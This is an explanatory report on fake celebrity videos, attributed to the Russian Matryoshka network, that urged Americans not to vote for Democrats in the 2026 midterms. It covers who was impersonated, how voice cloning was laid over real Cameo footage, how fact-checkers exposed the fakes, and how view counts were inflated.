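# The fake celebrity videos urging Americans not to vote for Democrats in the 2026 midterms

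## What were the fake celebrity videos, and when did they appear?

In September 2026, short videos appeared on social media in which well-known American actors seemed to call Democrats criminals and tell viewers not to vote for them in the November 3 midterm elections. The actors never said these words. Whoever made the videos laid new speech over real footage of the actors and added the logo of a news organisation that was not involved, at first CNN. Researchers traced the videos to a Russian network of fake accounts known as Matryoshka, Operation Overload or Storm-1679.

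### A typical video

One of the best-documented clips shows the actor Rachael Harris. It appeared on X on September 18 with two others, in a post whose author claimed to be "joining the stars" and invited readers to join the #AllDemocratsAreCriminals campaign. Harris wears a black turtleneck, a black hat and glasses, and the New York Times logo is in the upper right corner. A voice that sounds like hers says she has a new Netflix project, "The Party of Sodom", about dark conspiracy theories involving Democrats, and that she supports the campaign.

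The fact-checking site Lead Stories, in *FAKE New York Times Videos Of Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris, Sean Astin* (2026), found the original video on Harris's page at Cameo, where celebrities record short personal videos for paying customers. Harris wears the same clothes in both videos, but never mentions the campaign in the original. The Internet Movie Database lists no film called "The Party of Sodom", and a search of the Times's website found no report of such an endorsement. The clips of Milano and Astin in the same post also come from Cameo recordings.

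The first clips, which appeared a week earlier, closely followed a script. The Russian investigative outlet The Insider described sixteen of them in *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026), including clips impersonating Sarah Jessica Parker, Julia Roberts and Christopher Lloyd. All sixteen carry the hashtags #midterms2026 and #AllDemocratsAreCriminals, along with CNN's logo, which makes them look like CNN segments to someone scrolling through a feed. In most, the celebrity claims to have "learned something" about the Democrats so disturbing that voting for them is no longer possible. The accusations range from corruption to the exploitation of children, and some clips also accuse a particular candidate. Every clip ends by urging viewers to share the video and not to support Democrats at the polls.

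### Deepfakes, cloned voices and influence operations

A deepfake is video or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The imitation does not have to be perfect. *Viral video of celebrities wearing t-shirts protesting against Kanye West*, by the British fact-checkers at Full Fact, uses the word for AI mimicry of a public figure's face or voice that is at least partly successful. The Harris clip is a deepfake because its audio is forged, even though the face is her own and many people associate deepfakes with swapped faces.

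Such forgeries are made with voice cloning, which uses AI and recordings of a person to generate new speech that sounds like them. According to the journalist Zev Shalev (2026), in *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting*, the operators behind the Parker clip took real footage of her, cloned her voice, added the new audio and put CNN's logo on the result.

Some similar fakes from the same month did not use a cloned voice. On September 22, an account on X posted a 47-second video of the singer Billie Eilish with The Washington Post's logo and captions claiming that the Democratic Party had paid her $120 million. Lead Stories, in *FAKE Washington Post Captions Added to Real Vanity Fair Video* (2026), matched the footage to a Vanity Fair interview from December 2024. The captions were fake, and making the video would have required only ordinary editing software.

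*ABC, CNN and CBS Did NOT Report That Fred Durst, Krist Novoselic* (Lead Stories, 2026) examines another post from the same day, which held three clips about rock musicians. The clip about Durst, the singer of Limp Bizkit, probably contains synthetic speech, since a detection tool gave it a score of 97.9%, but the voice is a narrator telling viewers what Durst supposedly said. The clip about Novoselic, Nirvana's bassist, has no voice, only text over a slideshow. "Deepfake" therefore describes these clips loosely or not at all, unlike the ones in which an actor seems to speak.

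The celebrity videos were part of an influence operation, a covert, coordinated effort to shape what people believe or how they vote. The accounts hid who ran them and posted clips made from a single template, under the same hashtags, within two days. By contrast, an American who writes under their own name that all Democrats are criminals is giving an opinion, however crude.

Such an operation tries to influence voters, whereas tampering with the vote means interfering with the voting process itself, for instance by breaking into voting equipment or altering the count. American officials reported signs of influence but not of tampering. *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), published by the Ukrainian outlet NV, summarised a New York Times report of September 18 that said officials had found no evidence that Russia was trying to compromise voting equipment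 or interfere with the mechanics of voting.

A month later, intelligence agencies had still found no proven Russian attempt to hack the election system or campaign networks, according to *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), an article in the Russian news outlet Meduza that drew on reporting by Politico. Shalev wrote that the network behind the celebrity clips had earlier targeted vote-counting machinery, but neither official account supports that. Hacking and influence overlap somewhat, because a campaign that convinces people the count is crooked can damage an election without touching a machine. Officials watched for such campaigns too, and treated them as influence.

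On November 3 Americans were to elect the entire House of Representatives, 35 senators and 36 governors. Republicans held both chambers of Congress. According to The Insider, polls in mid-September gave Democrats a strong chance of winning the House, while the Senate races were closer. A Democratic majority in either chamber could block President Trump's legislation and investigate his administration. The three clips about rock musicians ended with this list of offices, which was one of the few accurate statements in them.

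### Timeline

- September 11–12: At least eight posts on X carried the first sixteen clips, two to a post.
- By the early hours of September 12: The cable news channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, broke the story. The reporter was Brandy Zadrozny, whom the network soon impersonated as well.
- September 14: The Insider published its account of the sixteen clips.
- By September 18: A second wave of videos followed the first, on X and Bluesky.
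- September 18: The New York Times reported on both waves and on US intelligence assessments of Russia's plans.
- September 22: Similar fakes appeared on X with the logos of ABC, CBS, CNN and The Washington Post.
- October 16: Bloomberg reported that fake engagement was inflating the view counts of Russian bots' posts on X.
- October 21: Politico published what Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the intelligence committees, had to say about a classified report they had received earlier that week.
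- November 3: Election Day.

The second wave is harder to date than the first. According to NV's summary, the Times placed two waves within the week before its report and described videos about Democratic candidates for the Senate, some made to look like reports from CNN, the BBC or the Times. The post with the Harris clip appeared the same day as the Times report and carries the Times's logo, so it may belong to the second wave or may be the start of another. The September 22 fakes appeared too late for the Times to have counted them.

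Other false videos from the same autumn are easy to confuse with the celebrity clips but were separate from them. On October 20, videos appeared on X that baselessly accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual assault. One post drew more than 1.3 million views. Some of the celebrity clips also named Talarico, but according to Meduza, researchers told NBC News that the sexual assault videos came from Storm-1516, a separate Russian operation known for staged videos that accuse politicians of crimes. On October 28, MPR News carried an Associated Press story, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), about videos that misused real people's names and photographs to spread falsehoods about two Democratic Senate candidates.

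### When the first video appeared

Published accounts say the videos appeared on September 11–12, in "the past few weeks" or in "early September", but these accounts are based largely on the same sixteen videos.

The Insider found the precise dates using links from Antibot4Navalny, an anonymous group also called Bot Blocker. According to the German broadcaster DW, the group began by exposing disinformation about the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and now tracks Russian influence operations. The Insider counted at least eight posts on September 11 and 12, each with two videos. That makes sixteen videos, the same number the group had passed on, so the whole first batch appeared on those two days.

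The phrase "over the past few weeks" comes from Olga Lautman (2026), in *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms*, a newsletter article of September 16. Lautman also counted sixteen videos, and all five of the actors she named are on The Insider's list. She cited no post from before September 11. Her article describes several weeks of activity by the same network, but in Europe, where it was spreading fakes about politicians in Germany, Sweden and France. That may explain the longer time span.

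In an article written six weeks after the event, Meduza said that reports of interference first surfaced in "early September." For the warning about celebrity deepfakes, it linked to the Russian edition of The Insider's report, so "early September" is a rounded version of the same date, not independent evidence of an earlier one.

MS NOW's report on the videos appeared no later than September 12, because a reader copied a column about it to the forum Free Republic at 3:00 a.m. Pacific time that day. In the column, *Dems Try to Reboot Russiagate*, Daniel Greenfield (2026) mocked the report as a fuss over videos that hardly anyone had seen, and quoted its remark that the most popular posts had drawn "just dozens of interactions". He was also not sure that the videos were Russian. In *Putin Revives His War on American Elections*, written on September 18, David Corn (2026) placed the MS NOW report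 in the previous week, which is consistent with that date.

Before 3:00 a.m. on September 12, somebody had posted the first clips, Antibot4Navalny had noticed them, MS NOW had reported on them and Greenfield had written his reply. The first clips were therefore almost certainly online on September 11, probably early that day. A post from a day or so before would not be surprising, particularly as The Insider wrote "at least" eight. But September 11, 2026 is the earliest date for an actual post in any of these accounts, and nothing in them supports a start several weeks earlier.

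## Which public figures were impersonated, and what were they made to say?

Published accounts name fifteen entertainers and one journalist whom the operators impersonated. The evidence is firmer for the twelve entertainers named by The Insider and Lead Stories, which worked from the posts themselves, than for the other three. *U.S. Intelligence Warns of Russian Disinformation Campaign Targeting 2026 Midterm Elections* (Torres, 2026), a CubaHeadlines summary of a New York Times report, names Jamie Lee Curtis. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) reproduces a Bloomberg passage that names Robert De Niro and Cher.

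| When the videos appeared | Who seems to speak in them | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 11–12, with CNN's logo | Ed Begley Jr., Alyson Hannigan, Melora Hardin, Christopher Lloyd, Sarah Jessica Parker, Eric Roberts, Julia Roberts, Jeri Ryan, Lea Thompson and others | The Insider |
| By September 17 | Brandy Zadrozny, the MS NOW reporter | Shalev |
| Mid-September, with a false attribution to the New York Times | Jamie Lee Curtis | Torres |
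| September 18, with the New York Times's logo | Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris, Sean Astin | Lead Stories |
| By October 16 | Robert De Niro, Cher | Political Wire, quoting Bloomberg |

### The names, wave by wave

The list for September 11–12 is incomplete. The Insider named nine people and said there were others, so if each of the sixteen clips used a different actor, seven remain unnamed. The same nine appear in The Insider's Russian article, *Бот-сеть «Матрёшка» начала кампанию по вмешательству в выборы в Конгресс* (2026), published two days before the English one. Shalev listed the same five actors that Lautman had listed a day earlier, and quotes her, so Shalev's list is not independent confirmation of Lautman's.

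Greenfield said that, apart from Julia Roberts and Parker, the choice of actors was "on the obscure side". That description doesn't fit Christopher Lloyd, who played the inventor in *Back to the Future*, but several of the others are best known for television series of the 1990s and 2000s, such as Ryan for *Star Trek: Voyager* and Hardin for *The Office*. The actors may have been chosen partly because their footage was easy to get, since at least the September 18 clips came from Cameo.

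It is unclear when the De Niro and Cher clips appeared. Meduza named both, along with Julia Roberts, when describing Antibot4Navalny's September warning, and linked to The Insider's Russian article, which mentions Roberts but not the other two. Bloomberg had named the same three people in the same order a week before Meduza did, and Meduza cites the Bloomberg article further down. Meduza's journalist probably took the names from Bloomberg and attached the wrong link.

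The clips of De Niro and Cher probably came after the first batch. The Insider named Melora Hardin but neither of them, which would be odd if they had been in that batch. Greenfield, who was replying to MS NOW's report on the first batch, also saw only two famous names in it. The only evidence for the De Niro and Cher clips may be a single Bloomberg report. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but it said only that clips of this kind began appearing in early September, without dating each one.

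According to Torres, subtitles in the Curtis video presented her as a critic of Democratic policies on transgender rights, and her publicist denied that the video was genuine. Torres does not mention a cloned voice, so this fake may have relied on false subtitles alone. The video was part of one of two waves that Torres dated to the week of September 14. If that dating is exact, the sixteen CNN clips came before both waves. NV's summary of the same Times report is less precise, and by its account the CNN clips could be the first wave.

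Two more people may have been impersonated, but the evidence is weak. Lead Stories searched the Times's website for reports about the September 18 clips, and one archived search that it links to contains "dicaprio" and "braeden", presumably the actors Leonardo DiCaprio and Eric Braeden, next to the slogan "all democrats are criminals". The fact-checkers may have seen clips of the two actors or may only have been following up a rumour, so the search terms are not enough to add either man to the list.

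The table also leaves out Billie Eilish, Fred Durst and Krist Novoselic because the musicians themselves did not seem to speak in the September 22 fakes.

Fake celebrity videos were still appearing in late October. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), published on October 23, lists AI-manipulated videos of celebrities among the material Russian operatives were releasing as the election approached. APA's *Verfälschte Kurzvideos kursieren vor US-Midterms* (2026), a pre-election fact-check by Austria's national news agency, describes AI-altered videos in which prominent people seem to recommend how to vote. Neither report names any additional celebrities.

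### The script and the slogan

Most of the first sixteen clips share a script. Only what the actor has "learned" about the Democrats has to change from clip to clip, whether that is corruption, hormone therapy or the war in Ukraine, so making sixteen videos in two days is much less work than it sounds.

The script also presents each actor as a disappointed supporter. Someone who can "no longer" vote for a party was presumably willing to before, and an accusation from a former supporter tends to be more persuasive than one from an opponent. CNN's logo fits this approach. The Insider's Russian article noted that people have traditionally regarded the channel as pro-Democratic, a remark missing from the English version.

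The clips share the slogan #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. The operators presented it as a campaign that people could join, although the published accounts give no evidence of a real movement behind it. Whoever wrote the September 18 post, which contained three forged celebrity endorsements, posed as an ordinary user who had seen the stars "calling on others to join them" and was now doing so.

The Harris clip in that post departs from the script by having the fake Harris promote her own work, a nonexistent Netflix project called "The Party of Sodom", instead of reporting a shocking discovery. The title alludes to the biblical city that God destroyed for its wickedness. The project is supposedly about dark conspiracy theories involving Democrats, which lets the clip suggest terrible crimes without describing any. Promoting it also gives her an ordinary reason to be talking to a camera, since actors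 often promote their projects.

Some of the clips seem not to have mentioned the campaign aloud. Bloomberg, as quoted by Political Wire, wrote that "some" of the celebrity clips urged people to join it. The Insider found the hashtag on all sixteen of the first videos, but a hashtag can accompany a video without being spoken in it.

### The accusations

The accusations are fabricated. The actors did not make them, and none of the journalists and fact-checkers who described the videos reported any evidence that they were true. They fall into six themes, which often overlap:

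- **Children.** The fake celebrities call Democrats "pedophiles" and accuse them of using children "for their own purposes". This is the gravest of the charges, and The Insider put it in the headline of both versions of its article.
- **Ukraine.** Democrats supposedly support "the Zelensky regime". The phrase treats Ukraine's elected president as an illegitimate ruler and is much more typical of Russian state media than of American campaign advertising.
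- **Religion and family.** The party supposedly popularises the "rejection of family and faith".
- **Transgender issues.** Some of the first clips accuse Democrats of promoting hormone therapy. The Curtis video returned to the subject.
- **Immigration.** Lautman listed this among the themes of the first clips, and the claim about Roy Cooper, a candidate for the Senate, is an example.
- **Corruption.** The Insider reported this charge against Democrats in general. Bloomberg found it in many other videos about individual candidates.

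Some of these themes relate to real politics. Many Democrats have supported aid to Ukraine, and many defend access to hormone treatment for transgender people. Americans can object to either position independently of Russian influence. The makers of the clips invented the celebrities' objections and the claim that the whole party consists of criminals. The accusation of paedophilia has no basis in any Democratic position.

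Much of this material had already appeared in Europe. According to Lautman, the same network had spread videos that linked Swedish politicians to paedophiles and financial criminals, and others that accused the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, of stealing €700 million meant for Ukraine. The German videos ended much like the American ones, by urging people to send them to family and friends "by any means".

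Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, told NPR that Russian operations had used the same approach in half a dozen European countries within six months. He said they choose whatever will make a candidate "seem degenerate, seem corrupt, seem incapable". He was speaking about Russian operations in general, but the celebrity clips fit his description in part, since they mostly allege degeneracy and corruption and rarely incompetence.

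### Claims about particular candidates

Some clips attack a candidate by name. The only such claim that The Insider described in detail is a false one about Roy Cooper, a former governor of North Carolina who was running for the Senate there. In the English article, a fake celebrity accuses Cooper of calling for another 12 to 15 million immigrants to enter the country if Americans want cheap groceries. In the Russian article's shorter version, Cooper wants to bring in another 15 million migrants. The English wording is probably closer to the clip, since the clip was in English and the Russian reads like a paraphrase.

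The detail about groceries makes this claim more specific than the others. It sounds like something a politician might have said and an opponent dug up. It also combines immigration and food prices, which matter to many voters. Unlike the claim that every Democrat is a criminal, a viewer couldn't rule this one out without looking up what Cooper had said.

Shalev reported that the celebrity clips also named Jon Ossoff, the sitting senator from Georgia, and James Talarico, the candidate in Texas. Both men appear in a longer list from Torres, who wrote that the network had targeted nine Democratic candidates for the Senate:

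- Jon Ossoff in Georgia
- Sherrod Brown in Ohio
- Roy Cooper in North Carolina
- Troy Jackson in Maine
- Chris Pappas in New Hampshire
- Mary Peltola in Alaska
- Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan
- James Talarico in Texas
- Joshua Turek in Iowa

Before the election, Democrats held three of these seats, in Georgia, Michigan and New Hampshire, and hoped to win the other six, which Republicans held.

Only Cooper, Ossoff and Talarico are tied to the celebrity videos by name. Torres's list covers all the network's videos, so a fake celebrity may not have attacked each of the nine. 24 Канал's *Россия вмешивается в выборы в США посредством новой кампании дезинформации* (2026), a Ukrainian news channel's summary of the same Times report, describes fakes in which Hollywood stars seem to discuss the contest for the Senate, but it does not match stars to candidates. Bloomberg distinguished the celebrity clips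 from "scores of other clips" with false allegations about Democratic candidates.

The celebrity videos kept the real person's face and replaced the words. By contrast, Storm-1516, the operation behind the false sexual assault accusation against Talarico, typically films hired actors and uses AI to swap their faces, according to Linvill.

### What the videos asked viewers to do

The best evidence is that the videos told people to reject Democrats, though some accounts say they told people to vote Republican or to stay at home. The Insider reported that each of the first sixteen clips ends with a call to share it and not to support Democratic candidates. The September 18 post asked readers "not to vote for Democrats in November". Lautman and Meduza described the message the same way.

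The claim that the videos promoted Republicans goes back to MS NOW. Greenfield quoted a line from the channel's report, apparently the one beneath the headline, in which Hollywood actors tell voters to disavow the Democratic Party "and vote Republican". He replied that none of the videos seemed to tell people to vote Republican. Greenfield is a partisan critic who wanted to play the story down, but The Insider and Lead Stories, which both considered the videos serious enough to expose, didn't report any such appeal either. An editor at MS NOW may have treated a call to reject one party as a call to vote for the other.

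According to The Insider, the fake Parker clip ends like the other fifteen, with a call not to support Democratic candidates. Shalev wrote that it tells Democrats "not to vote in November", which would mean staying at home, but this is probably a shortened version of "not to vote for Democrats".

Telling people to stay at home is an attempt to suppress votes, while telling them to reject a party is a dishonest form of ordinary campaigning. In a race between two candidates, a Democratic voter who stays at home reduces the Democrat's margin by one vote, and one who switches to the Republican reduces it by two. The celebrities in the clips appeared to tell viewers neither to stay at home nor to switch. Either response would have hurt Democratic candidates, so each is a reasonable guess about what the operators wanted.

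### The fake retraction by Brandy Zadrozny

The operators soon impersonated Zadrozny, the journalist who had exposed them. Her report on the campaign had come out by September 12, and on September 17 Shalev reported that fake clips were circulating in which Zadrozny seemed to retract it.

The fake Zadrozny clips had a different purpose from the clips of fake actors, which accuse Democrats. In them, she withdraws an accusation against the people who made the videos. A viewer who believed her would conclude that the celebrity clips were genuine, or at least that nobody had shown them to be Russian. Even a viewer who did not believe her might be unsure which video of a journalist to trust.

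Shalev concluded that people who impersonate their own debunkers "expect to get caught and have decided it doesn't matter". That is plausible, since Zadrozny could deny the fake retraction as soon as she heard of it. But it could still fool people who never saw her denial, so the operators may have cared more about getting caught than Shalev thinks.

Only Shalev's report, among those discussed here, describes these clips, and it does not quote what the fake Zadrozny says. The clips fit the network's habit of using the credibility of Western news organisations. They probably existed, but their details are much less certain than those of the Harris clip, which anyone can compare with the original recording.

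## How were the videos made?

The makers of the celebrity clips put a cloned voice over real footage and added a news organisation's logo. In at least some of the clips, they also cut in other footage and put captions on the screen. The faces were real, so Meduza's description of the clips as "AI-generated videos" overstates the use of AI.

### Why change only the sound?

Voice-cloning software first learns how speech works in general from recordings of many speakers. It can then take one person's traits, such as pitch, accent and rhythm, from a short recording and produce new sentences in that voice. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) said this required 20 to 30 seconds of audio. Five months later, an article in Fortune (2025) said a few seconds were enough for a convincing clone with natural pauses and breathing noises. The estimates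 may differ because the software improved or because the writers had different standards for a convincing clone. Well-known actors have hours of interviews online, and even a short Cameo greeting may contain enough speech, so one recording can supply both the picture and the voice sample.

Generating the picture takes more work than changing the sound. Software that creates an actor from nothing has to keep the face, hair, hands and lighting consistent across 24 or more frames every second. Real footage already has that consistency, along with the actor's own mannerisms, so a forger who changes only the sound saves computing and effort. The saving is smaller than it used to be. According to Fortune, newer video models produce stable faces without the flicker and warping that once revealed deepfakes, and consumer tools have pushed the technical barrier "almost to zero".

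When a forger replaces only the sound of a video, the actor's lips still move to the original words. The forger can hide the mismatch by showing other footage while the voice continues. Lead Stories found that the September 18 clips of Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris and Sean Astin combined Cameo recordings with additional footage. The fact-checkers did not say why the makers had added it, but hiding the lips is a likely reason. Other forgers do the same. In the unrelated fake monologues that WNYC's *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* describes, the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel disappears after about ten seconds and his cloned voice continues over news footage.

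Captions let people follow the message with the sound off. They may also make a poor voice clone more convincing, because viewers who are reading have less reason to listen closely. The logo is the easiest part, since it is only a copied image pasted into a corner of the frame.

Using real footage has one serious drawback for a forger: somebody may find the original. A wholly generated video has no original to find.

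### The Lead Stories check

Lead Stories found the originals of all three September 18 clips by comparing them with videos on the actors' Cameo pages, and published its check on September 24. Harris wears the same outfit in both versions. Milano wears the same black and white top, with red glasses on her head, and Astin wears the same black T-shirt and glasses. None of the three actors mentions the "All Democrats Are Criminals" campaign in the Cameo videos.

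The fact-checkers found no such report on the New York Times's website, Google News or Yahoo News. Their failure to find one is fairly strong evidence here that none exists, because three actors joining such a campaign would have been major news, as Lead Stories pointed out, and the Times would hardly have published the story only through a stranger's account on X. Lead Stories concluded that the sound and captions were "completely fabricated".

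The footage matches a personal greeting from Cameo, not a news interview, so the Times logo is false. The actor says something else in the original, so somebody very likely replaced the sound.

Matching clothes alone would not quite prove that the videos were altered from ordinary greetings. Actors may record several greetings in one outfit, and a customer could in theory have ordered another one with a political script, as Russian propagandists tricked actors into recording misleading messages in 2023. But it is hard to believe that three actors agreed to denounce a whole party as criminals, or that Harris agreed to promote a Netflix project that does not exist. If the gestures also match second by second, that rules out a separate recording.

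Matching cannot identify who made a clip, or show whether the new voice came from software or a skilled impressionist. An automatic detector can help with the voice by checking the recording for traces that speech-generating software tends to leave, then returning a score. It is particularly useful when nobody can find an original, as with the narrator of the Fred Durst clip. The score is an estimate and can be wrong, especially when a social media platform has compressed the sound. A detector also cannot detect false subtitles. If a forger adds them to a real recording in a foreign language, the audio will pass the test because it is genuine.

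Detectors can also support the case that a video is real. A note that X users added to a post claimed that a video of the actor Mel Gibson criticising two California Democrats, Governor Gavin Newsom and Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass, was fake. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) tested the original recording from the summer of 2025 with six detectors, and all six rated it real. News organisations had also covered Gibson's remarks, which is probably better evidence, since the detectors may all make the same mistakes.

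Viewers can do a rougher version of this check themselves. DW's *Russian disinformation targets German elections* (2026) suggests asking whether the video appears on the news outlet's official account, whether its design matches the outlet's branding, where the footage comes from, and whether the video offers any verifiable evidence. The Harris clip fails the first test because an account with no visible connection to the Times posted it.

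### Did the CNN clips also use Cameo footage?

The source of the footage in the sixteen CNN clips is unknown. The Insider and Lautman both reported that the makers used real footage of the celebrities, but neither traced it to a particular recording.

Cameo is a plausible source for some of the footage. The clips that appeared a week later came from there, and Eric Roberts, one of the actors in the first batch, already had a Cameo account in 2024. Cameo is a less obvious source for Julia Roberts and Sarah Jessica Parker, because stars that famous have less reason to sell greetings to strangers and plenty of interviews with them are available online. The makers of the similar Billie Eilish fake used a Vanity Fair interview. The first batch may well have drawn on both Cameo videos and interviews.

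### Cameo videos in earlier Russian propaganda

Russian propagandists were using Cameo videos at least three years before the midterms. In July 2023, pro-Russian social media channels began circulating messages from American celebrities, including the actor Elijah Wood, that seemed to address Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Microsoft found seven such videos, according to The Record's *Russia doctors custom videos by US actors to create anti-Ukraine propaganda*. Somebody had apparently asked the actors to record a message pleading with "Vladimir", the Russian form of Zelensky's first name, to get help for substance abuse. The finished videos supported the false claim that Zelensky was a drug addict.

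The actors did say those words, but the request and the later editing were deceptive. Microsoft attributed the videos to an unknown Russia-aligned group, Thorbecke reported in *Russian propagandists exploited celebrity Cameo videos to spread disinformation, Microsoft says*. The episode is therefore a precedent for the method, but not evidence that Matryoshka was already using it.

A variation appeared in Moldova in early 2024. DFRLab's *US celebrities unwittingly recruited to undermine Moldova’s president* (2024) examined a TikTok video in which Eric Roberts, Lindsay Lohan, Dolph Lundgren and other celebrities seemed to oppose President Maia Sandu. Its makers probably ordered the messages through Cameo and then added misleading subtitles. An analyst interviewed for NPR's *Cameo is being used for political propaganda* (2024) thought the video was also meant to mock Western celebrities as willing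 to do anything for money.

The closest precedent dates from February 2026, seven months before the midterm clips. *Deepfake celebrity videos used to pressure Europe over Ukraine* (Paternoster and Schumann, 2026) describes videos in which actors such as Nikki Blonsky and Jon Seda seemed to demand that European leaders push Zelensky into a peace deal on Russia's terms. One video opens with a real Cameo recording of the actress Gabriella Pizzolo, then cuts to images of the war while a manipulated voiceover accuses European leaders of committing tax fraud to support Ukraine.

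Antibot4Navalny linked these videos to the Matryoshka network and said it had not previously seen the network spread videos with a hashtag, in this case #HollywoodagainstZelenskyy, or try to stage a real event. The posts invited people to a "flash mob against Zelenskyy" on Hollywood Boulevard. In September the network again combined forged celebrity voices with a hashtag campaign that viewers could supposedly join. Its operators seem to have reused a format they had tried out in videos about the war in Ukraine.

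Voice cloning made this kind of propaganda easier to produce. In 2023 the propagandists had to order a new Cameo video for each message, with a script innocent enough for an actor to read. With a cloned voice, they could write whatever they liked and reuse old footage. They may not have had to buy anything from Cameo in 2026, since anyone could watch the original Harris, Milano and Astin recordings on the actors' Cameo pages.

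### The fake endorsements of 2024

Fake celebrity endorsements were also common in the 2024 presidential election, but most of the best-known examples were still images or invented quotations. According to Chopra (2024), in *Taylor Swift endorsing Trump is only one election fake*, the News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, had listed 70 social media posts with fake endorsements or snubs by September 20 of that year. AI image generators made many of the fakes possible. One altered picture showed Lady Gaga with a "Trump 2024" sign, and other posts falsely claimed that Morgan Freeman had praised the prospect of a second Trump presidency.

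One of these fakes, a doctored photograph of Bruce Springsteen in a "Keep America Trumpless" shirt, was aimed at Trump. Some spread through hidden accounts, but Trump himself shared images suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him, some of which showed signs of being AI-generated. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, called that post "particularly devious" because it mixed real and fake pictures. The 2026 clips also mix real and false parts, but these are harder to separate because they are the picture and sound of a single video.

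A CNN clip from 2024 is technically closer to the midterm videos. Somebody took real footage of David Chalian, the channel's political director, and altered the sound so that he seemed to swear and repeat a slur about Michelle Obama. The false words began 13 seconds into the 31-second clip. The American fact-checker PolitiFact exposed the fake by comparing it with the original broadcast, and a CNN spokesperson confirmed that it was doctored. The makers of the midterm videos were therefore using a technique already in use during the previous American election.

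### How the network came to use AI

In October 2024, the security company Recorded Future (2024) judged that Matryoshka was almost certainly using generative AI, and described the network's use of AI voiceovers and imagery as "exploratory".

The experiment soon became routine. *Stolen voices*, a study of 135 pieces of the network's content by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation based in London, found that the network had impersonated more than 80 organisations in the first three months of 2025. Many of the videos combined real footage with an AI-generated voice, the same basic method used in the celebrity clips. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* treated AI voiceovers as one of several signs that a post came from the network.

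The largest count comes from *Operation Overload*, a 2025 report by the Finnish company CheckFirst and its partner, the nonprofit Reset Tech. They had recorded nearly 600 unique fakes since September 2024, which misused the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. They took the growing share of AI-generated material as a sign that the operators were using the wider range of tools now available. Their total also includes deceptively edited material, so it does not show how many fakes required AI.

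Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, a study of several influence operations including this one, concluded that AI had made production faster and increased its scale, but that quality remained low. In August 2026, DW called the network's videos about German elections professionally produced, though it found imperfect copies of real news formats among them. In one, an AI-generated voice accused Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner, of murdering a professional tennis player. The Berlin police told DW that no such killing had recently taken place.

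The September videos were harder to make convincing than the Wegner video, even though tools for imitating voices had become cheap. Their voices had to sound like celebrities whom viewers may have heard for decades, while an anonymous narrator like the one in the Wegner video only has to sound human.

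## Where did the videos spread, and how many people saw them?

The celebrity clips spread mainly on X, where probably few real people saw them. Posts by the network's bots could show as many as 200,000 views, but fake engagement inflated those counts. The most popular early posts drew only dozens of interactions. Nobody has published a count of the real viewers.

### Platforms and posting pattern

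The best-documented clips all appeared on X. The first sixteen were in at least eight posts of two videos each, and the clips of Milano, Harris and Astin were in a single post.

Some celebrity clips may also have appeared on Bluesky, a smaller platform similar to X. NV described two waves in mid-September that reached both platforms. Torres placed the Jamie Lee Curtis video in one of those waves, so it could have been on X, Bluesky or both. Copies may exist elsewhere too, since The Insider said the network launched identical material on several platforms at once.

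The network's operators create many fake profiles that pose as ordinary people, independent media outlets or think tanks. The Insider reported that these profiles publish dozens of posts a day and imitate local speech. The September 18 post, with its supposed fan "joining the stars", fits that description.

Eight posts in two days is a small number for this network. ISD's *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026) identified 269 of the network's posts in 21 days before regional and local elections in Germany, or about 13 a day. The documented celebrity posts are probably a small part of what the network published about the midterms.

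View counts are harder to interpret when a post contains two or three videos. X's public counter adds a view when a post appears on someone's screen, even if the person doesn't play a video. Someone who scrolled past the September 18 post would have added a view without watching any of its three clips, and could have added another by scrolling past it again.

### Dozens of interactions and 200,000 views

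MS NOW said the most popular posts had drawn "just dozens of interactions", a remark Greenfield quoted. Interactions are deliberate actions such as likes, reposts and replies, while Bloomberg's much larger numbers are views. According to Meduza's summary of the Bloomberg report, Russian bots' posts on X get tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of views but almost no likes or reposts. The view count can reach 200,000 in the first hour, after which it stops rising.

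The table also includes the October videos about James Talarico, which came from a different Russian operation, Storm-1516.

| Posts or videos | What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular early celebrity posts, by September 12 | Interactions | Dozens | MS NOW, quoted by Greenfield |
| Russian bots' posts on X, by October 16 | Displayed views in the first hour | Up to 200,000 | Bloomberg, summarised by Meduza |
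| One Talarico video, October 20–21 | Views within 24 hours | About 857,000 | Alethea, quoted by NPR |
| One Talarico post, by October 23 | Views | More than 1.3 million | NBC News, summarised by Meduza |

The figures from MS NOW and Bloomberg are compatible, because a post can have many views and hardly any interactions. Greenfield's conclusion that nobody had seen the videos before MS NOW's report is too strong, since most people who watch a video online don't like or share it. But treating 200,000 displayed views as 200,000 people would be a bigger mistake.

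MS NOW also counted interactions very early, when the posts were probably no more than a day or so old and some of the eight may not have appeared yet. The number could have grown later, but a large increase is unlikely because Bloomberg found five weeks later that the bots' posts drew almost no likes or reposts.

### Do Bloomberg's figures include the celebrity clips?

Bloomberg's finding that bots were inflating view counts includes the celebrity clips. In the passage that Political Wire reproduced, Bloomberg referred to "fictitious posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates" and then described the clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher.

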